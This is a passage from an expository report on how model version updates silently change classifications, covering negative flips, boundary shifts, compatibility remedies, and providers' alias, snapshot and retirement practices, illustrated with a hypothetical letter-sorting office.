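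Averaging many networks worked even better. With 16 networks in each version, negative flips fell to 1.70%. But this takes about 16 times the computing power, and the old version must already have been an average of many networks.

Updates that add categories are harder, because each new category takes space from its neighbours. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training. The old categories must outscore the new ones despite this bonus, so the network learns to separate them by a wider margin. They remove the bonus when the model is in use, so borderline cases tend to go to the old categories. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new categories, they also train the network to imitate a second model trained without the bonus.

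#### Averaging the weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, worked on sorting short texts, which is closer to the letter office. They start the new version from the old one's weights, train it on the old and new data together, and then average the two sets of weights $\theta$:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

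On questions from bank customers, ordinary retraining produced 3.0% negative flips. Starting from the old weights reduced this to 1.6%, and averaging reduced it to 0.8%. The developer can choose $\alpha$ after training and raise it later if users complain. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

Averaging the weights of the old and new versions works only when the two are closely related. When Schumann and colleagues trained the new version separately from the same pretrained model, mixtures of the two versions had low accuracy. Averaging also did no better than ordinary retraining when they added a fourth topic to a model that sorted news into three.

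#### An adapter for language models

Developers often fit a large language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the base model. When the base model is updated, they train a new adapter, and Echterhoff and colleagues found negative flips after such updates. Their method, MUSCLE, continues to train the new adapter on the same task. At each token, it checks whether the adapted model predicts the right token. If so, training pulls the model towards the new version trained in the usual way. Otherwise, it pulls the model towards the old version.

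*MUSCLE* reports negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, but only for summaries of conversations, where any fall in a word-overlap score counts as a negative flip. Two equally good models would each score lower than the other about half the time, so these rates have little bearing on sorting cases into categories. On multiple-choice and maths tasks, the rate was between 2% and 12%.

#### What the remedies cost

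The table gives a selection of results, with all test cases as the denominator:

| Remedy | Update | Negative flips without remedy | With remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Photographs, same network trained again | 6.44% | 2.35% | −0.2 |
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Photographs, larger network and more data | 3.56% | 2.34% | −4.8 |
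| Wider margins (Ricci and colleagues) | Photographs, categories added | 9.15% | 6.09% | +0.1 |
| Averaged weights (Schumann and colleagues) | Bank customers' questions, more data | 3.0% | 0.8% | −0.7 |
| MUSCLE (Echterhoff and colleagues) | Choosing the best ending for a text, Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 10.27% | 6.10% | +6.6 |
| MUSCLE (Echterhoff and colleagues) | The same task, Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 3.09% | 3.33% | −0.2 |

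Keeping a new version compatible with the old one sacrifices little accuracy when the two are about equally good, but it can sacrifice a lot when the new version is much better. In the second row, the developer gives up nearly five points of accuracy to avoid negative flips on 1.2% of cases, which few institutions would want. Phi 2 was eight points more accurate than its predecessor on this task, and MUSCLE made negative flips slightly more common there.

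The Llama result, a 40% cut in negative flips, is the largest that Echterhoff and colleagues report. Much of it comes from the jump in accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors also makes fewer new ones. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, falls from 52% to 41%, a reduction about half as large.

### Preserving the old version's errors

A new version identical to the old one has no negative flips and scores 100% on both BTC and BEC. Correcting an old error improves none of these three measures, so an institution that looked only at compatibility would have no reason to update. Some of the training methods also copy the old model's errors directly. Bansal and colleagues observed that one variant of their penalty, which trains the new model to imitate the old one on every example, also pushes it towards the old model's mistakes.

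Researchers disagree about whether a new version of a model should ever repeat the old version's errors. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) treats a change from one wrong category to another as harmless. Echterhoff and colleagues count it as a flip. They argue that users may have found ways to cope with a familiar error, so if the new version can't give the right category, it should at least give the same wrong one.

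The dispute matters only when there are three or more categories. Suppose the office sorts letters by department, and the old version always sends letters about funeral grants to the pensions team, which knows to forward them. If an update sends them to the housing team instead, accuracy stays the same, but the letters will probably wait longer while that team works out where they belong. Echterhoff and colleagues seem to be right about cases like this.

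But their argument depends on somebody noticing the error. If the old version tended to file letters in broken English as routine, perhaps nobody noticed, and the writers simply waited. In that case, no one has developed a workaround for an update to disrupt, and a method that keeps the new version close to the old one may preserve the error. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could transfer old biases, but they did not test for this. An institution would have to look for such patterns itself before deciding which ones to keep.

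### When nobody knows the right answer

All three measures need a right answer for every case. So do the training methods that treat the old version's successes differently from its failures. People may not agree on the answer for borderline cases such as the tenant's letter, so whether a move counts as a negative flip depends on who labelled the sample.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in preference tuning, in which developers train a language model towards the answers people prefer. Most of the questions had no single right answer, so they counted a negative flip when a judge rated the tuned model's answer below the untuned model's. In one experiment the rate was 24%, 40% or 56%, depending on which of three AI models was the judge. Their remedy pulls the tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour wherever it seems to have got worse. It reduced the three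 rates to 21%, 32% and 47%, which were smaller changes than the differences between judges.

If the office treats the old version's labels as correct, every change counts as a negative flip, the negative flip rate equals churn, and the old version becomes the standard for what "urgent" means. It would be better to have several people label each letter in the sample and to compute the three measures only on letters where they agree. For the rest, the office can still report churn. In those cases, people probably relied on consistency, meaning that two tenants who write with the same problem a month apart get the same treatment. The office can check for that without deciding which treatment is right.

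### What is left for a customer

An office that rents a model through an endpoint cannot use the training remedies, because it cannot average the model's weights or add a penalty to its training. The provider could, but it doesn't have the office's labelled letters and doesn't know what the office means by "urgent". So a new version may still pass the provider's tests that the old one passed, but missort many of the office's letters that the old one sorted correctly.

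*RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a company replaces its retriever (the part of a system that finds relevant documents) with one that somebody else trained. The company cannot retrain the replacement, so *RAGFlip* measures which queries get worse results and leaves the new retriever unchanged.

A customer can do a little more if both versions are still available. Adam and colleagues run each case through both and use the new version's label only where the new version is more confident. Every label comes from one version or the other, so this can't produce more negative flips than switching completely. They also proved that accuracy will be at least as high as the new version's if both models meet the demanding condition of perfect calibration, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sheng and Lu tried a similar fallback that sends risky cases to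 the old model, but their signals for spotting those cases require access to the model's internals, which most endpoints don't give.

Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, assume that confidence scores are unreliable and use only the labels. Their method is for someone who owns a large unlabelled collection, such as photographs, and must decide whether to accept a new model's labels. It estimates how likely each label is to be right from how often each model confuses one category with another. It then replaces the old label only if

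$$\frac{P(\text{new label right})}{P(\text{old label right})}>\frac{\text{cost of a negative flip}}{\text{benefit of a correction}}$$

Suppose the office's old version labels a letter urgent and the new one labels it routine, and that in both categories the old version is 90% accurate and the new one 91%. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, as the method assumes by default, the left side is (0.91 × 0.10) / (0.09 × 0.90), or about 1.12. An office that considers a new error at least 25% worse than a correction is good would keep the old label in every disagreement, so the update would change no labels.

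If the office specifies that only a tenth of its letters are urgent, the ratio for this letter rises to about 10, so the method moves it to the routine pile. The method would almost never move a letter from routine to urgent. To prevent this, the office would have to set a higher penalty for missing an urgent letter. The calculation also assumes that the two versions err independently, which Träuble and colleagues admit is unlikely for models trained on similar data. The office would need some labelled letters to estimate the error rates.

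A simpler choice is to let neither version decide when they disagree. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that either keeps a model's answer or withholds it, with a threshold that limits how many correct answers are lost. The office could similarly have a person read each letter on which the two versions disagree. At 11% churn, that would add about 1,100 letters a month. The office would also have to pay to run both models, and could do this only until the provider retires the old one.

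## When a new version applies the same category more strictly or more loosely

Churn and negative flips count a letter that moves from urgent to routine the same as one that moves from routine to urgent, even though the first writer now waits longer for an answer and the second gets one sooner. A boundary shift occurs when cases move mostly in one direction because the new version draws the line between the two categories in a different place.

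### Two updates that each move 400 letters

Suppose the old version marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 letters urgent, and 750 of them are in fact urgent. It misses another 250 urgent letters, so it sorts 95% of all letters correctly. The office tries two updates. Each sorts 400 letters differently from the old version and leaves accuracy at 95%.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
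| Letters moved into the urgent pile | | 200 | 300 |
| Letters moved out of the urgent pile | | 200 | 100 |
| Size of the urgent pile | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Urgent letters caught | 750 | 750 | 850 |
| Urgent letters missed | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| Routine letters marked urgent | 250 | 250 | 350 |

Update A moves letters between piles with no consistent direction. Update B shifts the boundary of the urgent category, moving three letters into the urgent pile for each one it takes out. This adds a net 200 letters to the pile. If accuracy stays the same, B catches 100 more urgent letters and raises 100 more false alarms.

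If $I$ is the share of all letters that move into the urgent pile and $O$ the share that move out, then

$$\text{churn}=I+O\qquad\text{change in the urgent share}=I-O$$

Churn is 4% for both updates, but the urgent share stays the same under A and rises by two percentage points under B. The office can calculate both figures without knowing the correct labels, though it needs a statistical test to tell a small change in the urgent share from chance.

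Agreement with human labels, like accuracy, can hide a shift in how strictly a model applies a category. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, warns that a model can agree moderately well with human coders while assigning a category too often or too rarely. This mattered to the study's partners in city government, who wanted to know whether a monitoring tool overstates how common "not in my backyard" attitudes are.

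Staff at the letter office would notice update B within days. Suppose they can read 50 letters marked urgent on each of the month's 20 working days, which was just enough before the update. Now 60 arrive each day. By the end of the month the backlog is 200 letters, or four days' work, so a letter that used to be read within a day waits about four. The update catches 100 more urgent letters but delays all 850 that it catches, unless the manager moves staff from the routine queue, which makes routine letters wait longer.

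Update A doesn't change the workload, so the manager would see nothing unusual in the monthly totals, but 400 of the people who wrote in are treated differently. If half the letters that move in each direction are urgent, 100 people who needed a quick answer now wait in the routine queue, and 100 others who needed one no longer do.

A stricter version would do the reverse of B, moving 100 letters into the urgent pile and 300 out. The pile would shrink to 800, and the office would miss 350 urgent letters instead of 250. Staff would have time to spare and little reason to complain, so this is probably the harder shift to notice.

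### A moving scale and a fixed threshold

A change in scores can shift the boundary between categories even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the office marks a letter urgent if it scores at least 0.5, and the old version gives the tenant's letter 0.55. The new version scores every letter 0.4 lower in log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the scale on which a logistic regression sums its weighted inputs. The tenant's letter drops to 0.45 and goes to the routine pile. A letter that mentions suicide drops only from 0.97 to 0.96 and stays in the urgent pile. Only letters that scored slightly above the threshold change piles, all from urgent to routine. If the office lowers its threshold to about 0.40, every letter returns to its old pile.

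Real updates are rarely this tidy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score that version $v$ gives to case $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the model's assessment of the case on each criterion, $w_v$ are the weights of the criteria, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ turns the total into a score. If only the offset changes, as in the tenant's example, a new threshold restores the old classifications. A change in the weights puts the cases in a different order, and no threshold can restore the old order. If $g_v$ flattens, many cases get the same score and a threshold can't separate them.

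Zhang and Yang had three open models and their successors score proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which they class as mainly a change of offset. However, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, so moving the cut-off would not have restored the old selection. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of test cases that included deliberately flawed proposals, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small and could have been chance. Three updates are too few to show which direction is more common, but the Qwen result shows that newer versions aren't always stricter.

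Exam marking shows what a moving scale does to a fixed pass mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Update | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
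| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two cohorts could report a 133-point fall in marks even if both cohorts wrote equally well. If the human marks are taken as correct and the pass mark is 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Its successor marks 125 points higher on average, so it would presumably pass many of those essays.

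Sunkavalli also tested correcting each model's average using 100 essays with human marks. For Nova Lite, wrong fails dropped from 56% to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. The correction removes the average error but leaves the model's differences from the human marks on particular essays. In four of the five updates, agreement with the human marks also changed, so most of the updates did more than raise or lower marks overall.

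### The same instruction, read differently

Many institutions ask a language model to assign the category directly, so they have no numerical threshold to adjust, and the boundary depends on how the model interprets the instruction.

The clearest example comes from peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave 20 models the review form of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had them rate papers still under review from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% a 3 or a 4, and Opus 5.5 rated 10% that high. Between the two versions, 95 papers dropped from a 3 or 4 to a 1 or 2, and none moved up. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the share rated 3 or 4 fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers, and again none moved up. Results varied much less between runs of the same model. When Guo reran these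 four models on a separate sample of 24 papers, between one and five papers crossed the line between 2 and 3.

On that smaller sample, human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews. Opus 4.6 was much more generous, at 82%, while the newer Opus 5.5 was considerably harsher, at 12%. OpenAI's models were steadier, staying between 0% and 29% in every generation.

A more precise instruction did not help. When Guo told the models to give a 3 or a 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, the share receiving those scores rose to 92% with Opus 4.6 and stayed at 12% with Opus 5.5.

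To find the source of the difference, Guo removed the ratings and any verdicts from the written reviews and had each Opus version rate both versions' criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 points, and an OpenAI model that rated the same texts produced the same drop. After the reviews were rewritten again to remove evaluative wording, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6's. An AI model that checked these weaknesses against the papers found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. Much of the added strictness therefore came from finding more faults. A new version of a letter-sorting model could likewise mark more letters urgent under the same definition because it identifies more possible harms in each letter.

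Better information about the cases may not close such a gap. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal, and the difference between versions hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the versions differed because one had more information.

Updates can also make models stricter in different ways. Guo asked each model what percentile a paper belonged in among all submissions. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cut-offs between the 52nd and the 58th. Gemini's cut-off barely moved, from the 60th to the 62nd, but the newer model placed the typical paper at about the 57th percentile instead of the 75th.

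The order of the papers survived better than the ratings. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. When each version simply accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the original ratings. (Two random selections of that size would also agree on about 32.)

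The letter office could do something similar by marking the highest-scoring 10% of letters urgent each month. This would keep the pile at 1,000 whichever version it used. But in a cold winter, when more people write about heating they can't afford, the pile would also stay at 1,000, and the extra urgent letters would go to the routine queue. A quota suits a conference with a fixed number of places better than an office where the number of people in need changes.

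The size of a shift also depends on which cases the institution tests. Between the two Opus versions, the gap was 68 points on one sample of papers, 44 on another and only 14 on a set of older papers, few of which Opus 4.6 had accepted. An office that measures a shift on June's letters may find a different one on December's.

### Fixed prompts across four families of models

The broadest test of whether successive model versions apply the same instruction in the same way comes from search. Relevance judging means deciding how well a passage answers a query, and developers use the judgments to compare search engines. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on two public collections in which people had graded passages from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and set the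 temperature to zero.

The study used two prompts. With the simple one, UMBRELA, the model reads descriptions of the grades and chooses one. With the rubric prompt, EXAM, a model writes questions for each query, then rates how well the passage answers each question. A rule turns those ratings into a grade. The earliest version in each model line wrote the questions and all later versions used them, so only the grading could change between versions.

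Newer versions were not reliably better. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the human grades under the simple prompt fell from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on the other. For this update, Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% rate of negative flips, which they call "regressions".

The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but it only fits the paper's other figures as a share of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would lower agreement by at most 16 points, but agreement fell by 20 to 22. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong roughly half of the cases GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly, and it corrected GPT-4o Mini's errors on about 7% of all cases.

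This looks at least partly like a boundary shift. The correlation between model and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the first collection and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the second. GPT-5 Mini seems to have ranked the passages almost as well as GPT-4o Mini, but divided them into grades at different points.

The minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a much smaller effect, with a regression rate of 2.3% under the simple prompt. Some of that may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that average agreement hardly varied, but individual grades can change between runs even when the average is steady.

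The rubric prompt increased regressions in some updates and reduced them in others. In the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with the simple prompt and 11.5% with the rubric. In the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the rubric lowered it from 28.0% to 11.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change in the model can alter one step of the rubric and with it the final grade, while after a big change the explicit steps keep the model closer to its old behaviour. The lower GPT figure is also partly because GPT-4o Mini was right only about 45% of the time with the rubric, so it had fewer correct judgments to lose. The update still lost about a quarter of those judgments, compared with half under the simple prompt.

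However, a rubric does not guarantee stable results across versions. On the first collection, exact agreement under the rubric was 48% with Qwen 2.5, 15% with Qwen 3 and 56% with Qwen 3.5.

Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' reasoning to find the cause of each regression in the Gemini Flash line on the first collection. Under the rubric prompt, it attributed 33.3% of the 6,854 regressions to an overly strict threshold, meaning that the newer version gave a slightly relevant passage a zero, and another 8.2% to reading the criteria too rigidly. It attributed 14.2% to the opposite error, giving too much credit for a passing mention, and 18.3% to a final grade that contradicted the model's own reasoning. Under the simple prompt, it attributed only 0.8% to an overly strict threshold. The most common fault was giving one detail too much weight, at 31.3%.

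These percentages are rough. The model that made the diagnoses belongs to the same line as the models it diagnosed, and the researchers checked only 50 of the diagnoses by hand, though they found those sound. The sample also contains only judgments that went from right to wrong. It leaves out cases where a stricter version corrected a grade that had been too generous, so the 33.3% doesn't measure how far the boundary moved.

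### Medical and social-science labels

In medicine, one update came close to the letter office's imagined case, with steady accuracy and a moved boundary. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, had GPT-4 read transcripts of calls with heart patients and answer questions such as whether the patient had been in hospital. They compared versions from three dates:

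| GPT-4 version | Overall agreement with experts | Real events found | Non-events correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Between the first and last versions, overall agreement barely changed, but the share of real events that GPT-4 missed doubled from about 4% to 8%, while false alarms fell from about 9% to 2.5%. Someone who tested only in January 2024 would have seen false alarms double instead. (Overall agreement also counts answers of "uncertain" and "not mentioned", so it doesn't follow directly from the other two columns.)

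*AcuityBench* (2026) tests judgments of medical urgency, which are closer to the office's task, and reports errors by direction. In its question-and-answer format, GPT-4.1 rated 8.3% of clear cases as too urgent and 14.8% as not urgent enough. GPT-5.4 rated 14.2% as too urgent and 8.5% as not urgent enough. Their total error rates were nearly the same, at 23.1% and 22.7%. The benchmark lists them as separate models rather than as one update, but a clinic that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would see similar accuracy and many more patients in the urgent queue.

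The format of the task also affected how urgent the models rated cases. When they answered in ordinary conversation, all 12 models in the benchmark overrated the urgency of fewer cases and underrated the urgency of more. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of cases underrated rose from 7.1% to 25.0%. A clinic that changed its model and its interface at the same time would have trouble telling which change had affected how it sorted cases.

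Researchers who count categories face a similar problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared different models on the same texts and found that good overall scores can hide very different errors. On a set of tweets, their best-performing language model mislabelled 16% of the civil ones and 47% of the uncivil ones. Gemma 4 correctly labelled noticeably more of the uncivil tweets but mislabelled more of the civil ones. The choice of model could even reverse the sign of a statistical relationship estimated from the labels. They compared different models, not successive versions of one model, but an update that moves the boundary far enough could also reverse the direction of an institution's trend lines.

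### Shifts confined to one kind of case

An update can shift a category's boundary for some letters without changing the total. Suppose it moves 150 letters about evictions out of the urgent pile and 150 about medicines into it. The pile stays at 1,000 and the changes look random, but tenants now wait longer. If most of the eviction letters come from one neighbourhood or one group of migrants, the people in that group bear most of the delay. The office would see this only if it counted the moved letters separately by subject or by group.

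Refusals have changed in a similar way. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked how often several models refused to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly stable. GPT-5's refusal rate on Israel did not rise, but the following week its rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

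Dai and colleagues collected only about ten pages for most topics, so the rise on Israel may come to about four pages. Some of it may also be chance, since GPT-4.1 answered inconsistently over time on 5.6% of all pages. Refusing to repeat a text is not the same as sorting a post, though both depend on what a model counts as unacceptable. Still, an average would reveal little of the change on Israel, because GPT-4.1 refused only about 4% of all the text.

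The direction of a shift can also depend on the quality of the case. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals at some levels of quality and more lenient at others. Moving a single threshold would therefore help one set of applicants and make things worse for the other.

### Categories added, merged or removed

The letter office writes its own categories into the prompt, so a provider can't delete one, but many services come with a ready-made list. In February 2020, Google stopped labelling people in photographs as "man" or "woman" in Cloud Vision, a service developers use to tag images. It told VentureBeat that gender cannot be inferred from appearance and that the service would return a label such as "person" instead. Google also emailed developers to explain the change, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce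 bias* (2020).

If a picture archive used the service to count photographs of women and missed the email, its count for new photographs would have dropped to zero with no error message.

Adding a category can also move the old boundaries. Suppose the office buys a ready-made sorting service, and the provider adds "soon" between "urgent" and "routine". Some letters from each of the old categories now go into the new one. If the office's software sends only "urgent" letters to the front of the queue and treats all others as routine, letters that move from "urgent" to "soon" will wait as long as routine ones.

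Such changes also make versions harder to compare, because their lists of labels no longer match. The office first has to combine categories until the lists match. For Cloud Vision, that means counting "man" and "woman" as "person" in the old results. The measured churn could then be zero, even though a customer that relied on the distinction has lost it.

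## What a model name or version number guarantees

When the letter office's software sends a letter to a rented model, the request includes a model name. That name gets the office a working model, but not always the same one.

### The layers behind a name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe how a provider assembles a hosted model from several parts each time a request arrives. A change to any of these parts could move a borderline letter:

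| Layer | What it does | How a change could move a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text into an answer | A new version takes a stricter view of "serious harm" |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the servers store the weights | Rounding tips a letter that scored near the threshold |
| System prompt | Gives the model the provider's standing instructions | A new sentence urges the model to be cautious |
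| Safety filters | Check requests and answers | A filter blocks a letter that mentions suicide |
| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds them to the prompt | The search returns a different passage of the benefit rules |
| Serving software and hardware | Run the calculation | Small differences in arithmetic change a close call |
| Routing | Chooses which servers handle the request | The letter goes to servers that are trying out an update |

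Not every service has all of these layers. An office that only asks for "urgent" or "routine" may have no retrieval step. Providers can vary the layers by customer and region, so two branches of the office could send the same letter to the same model name on the same morning and reach different configurations.

### Aliases and snapshots

OpenAI's gpt-4o is an alias, which the company can point to a newer version, while gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot. But a name doesn't always show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with the 4.6 models, and it says it is a common misconception that undated names point to the latest version.

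Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights fixed for the life of the snapshot. It doesn't promise this for the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities), and it warns that updates to them occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Microsoft, which rents out models from OpenAI and other companies, also describes the weights of a generally available model as fixed, but goes further by saying that security patches "don't affect outputs". This can't be true of every word, since the way servers group requests can change a model's text even without a patch, but the patches may well leave nearly all labels unchanged.

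Many developers don't use snapshots. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) scanned 200 open-source projects that use language models and found that 72 (36%) called at least one model without fixing its version. Of 23 of these detections checked by hand, 22 were correct. The study did not measure how many cases the scan missed, so the true share could be higher. Open-source code may also be written less carefully than the code an insurer or a ministry runs.

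### What happens on the retirement date

Even a snapshot eventually disappears, because providers retire old models to make room for new ones. The current rules come from OpenAI's list of retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Microsoft's description of its model lifecycle and Google's changelog for its Gemini models:

| Provider | Notice for generally available models | What happens to requests afterwards |
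|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with the date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's settings |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to about four weeks in recent cases | In recent cases, they go to another model |

The notice can be shorter for some models. OpenAI gives at least three months for specialised variants and may give only two weeks for previews. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it said it would retire the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for models that appear to qualify for six. Anthropic gave customers about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5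 in November 2026.

When a request fails, the office can at least notice, because the letters go unsorted and somebody has to choose a new model. Google's practice of redirecting requests to a newer model keeps the software running but makes silent reclassification more likely. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it announced that it had replaced the model and that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog contains no earlier warning, though Google may have told customers in some other way. An office that had specified version 3.7 and changed nothing was using version 3.8 eight weeks after the older model's release.

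Larger changes have followed. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, records that Google has sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Google gave four weeks' notice and warned of incompatibilities that could break some customers' software. From 15 December, after two weeks' notice, it will send requests for gemini-4-argon, a model released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google says these two models accept the same requests, so existing software will keep working. An office that uses the model to sort letters will therefore get no error message when the model changes.

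#### Microsoft's three settings

Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose how their deployments are upgraded. They can have a deployment move to each new default version as it arrives, with at least two weeks' notice. They can keep it on its current version until that version retires, when it upgrades automatically. Or they can turn off automatic upgrades, and the deployment stops working on the retirement date unless someone has manually moved it to another version.

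Microsoft Tech Community, the company's blog for customers, recommends manual upgrades with a formal sign-off for high-risk uses and automatic upgrades for low-risk ones. The letter office probably belongs in the high-risk group. If nobody upgrades the model in time, every urgent letter may wait until staff notice and sort the pile by hand. That delay could be worse for one day than an automatic upgrade that misfiles a few letters, but the misfiling could continue for months.

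An automatic upgrade can skip several versions. When Microsoft retired two 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not offered until then on the regional service those deployments used. Customers could have tested GPT-5.1 on Microsoft's global service, which normally gets a replacement about 90 days before the old model retires. But an office that has to process its letters in one region might not have been allowed to send real letters to the global service.

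One of those two snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is available from OpenAI until January 2027. Customers who rent the model directly from OpenAI can therefore use it under the same name for more than nine months longer.

An institution has even less control when it uses a model inside another company's product. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reposts a Microsoft notice about Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. Microsoft gave administrators from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test their assistants before it switched the assistants from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Administrators could postpone the switch only once, by 30 days, although Anthropic itself kept Sonnet 4.5 available until 30 November. In Sunkavalli's comparison, the same update lowered essay marks by an average of 133 points.

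### Referential stability

In May, the office tests its model on a set of labelled letters and finds that it catches 75% of the urgent ones. In October, an auditor asks whether that figure still holds. That depends on whether the test was sound and whether the office's letters still go to the configuration it tested.

Ristea and Mavroudis call the property that the auditor needs referential stability. Let $i$ be a model name and $r(i;c)$ the configuration it leads to on occasion $c$. An occasion can differ from another in time, place or user. The name is stable over a set of occasions $C$ if it leads to a single configuration $s$ on all of them:

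$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\iff \exists s\;\forall c\in C:\; r(i;c)=s$$

A claim about a model is "bound" if the name stays stable for as long as people will rely on the claim, and the configuration can still be found. Otherwise it is "unbound". The office's 75% may be correct and still unbound. If the auditor repeats the test in October and gets 65%, nobody can tell whether the May test was flawed or the model has changed.

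Programmers who use the version-control system Git can refer to code in three ways. A branch, like a model alias, moves as the code develops. A tag, like a model snapshot, is supposed to stay put, although someone can move it. A hash is a string of characters computed from the content itself, so different content has a different hash. Customers of hosted models have nothing equivalent to a hash, so they must trust the provider when it says a snapshot has stayed the same.

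How stable a model name needs to be depends on what the office uses it for. An alias is usually enough to compare this morning's letters with this afternoon's. To handle a complaint about a letter sorted last year, the office needs a name that has referred to the same configuration for the whole year.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

Replies from one of OpenAI's older interfaces include a field called system_fingerprint, which looks a little like a hash and identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

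Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the values stayed the same. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names from one account in the United States, in batches of 100 requests. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, the number that controls the model's random choices. With nothing changing on their side, any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's. They collected 69,600 values, or 11,600 per name:

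| Name | Kind | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
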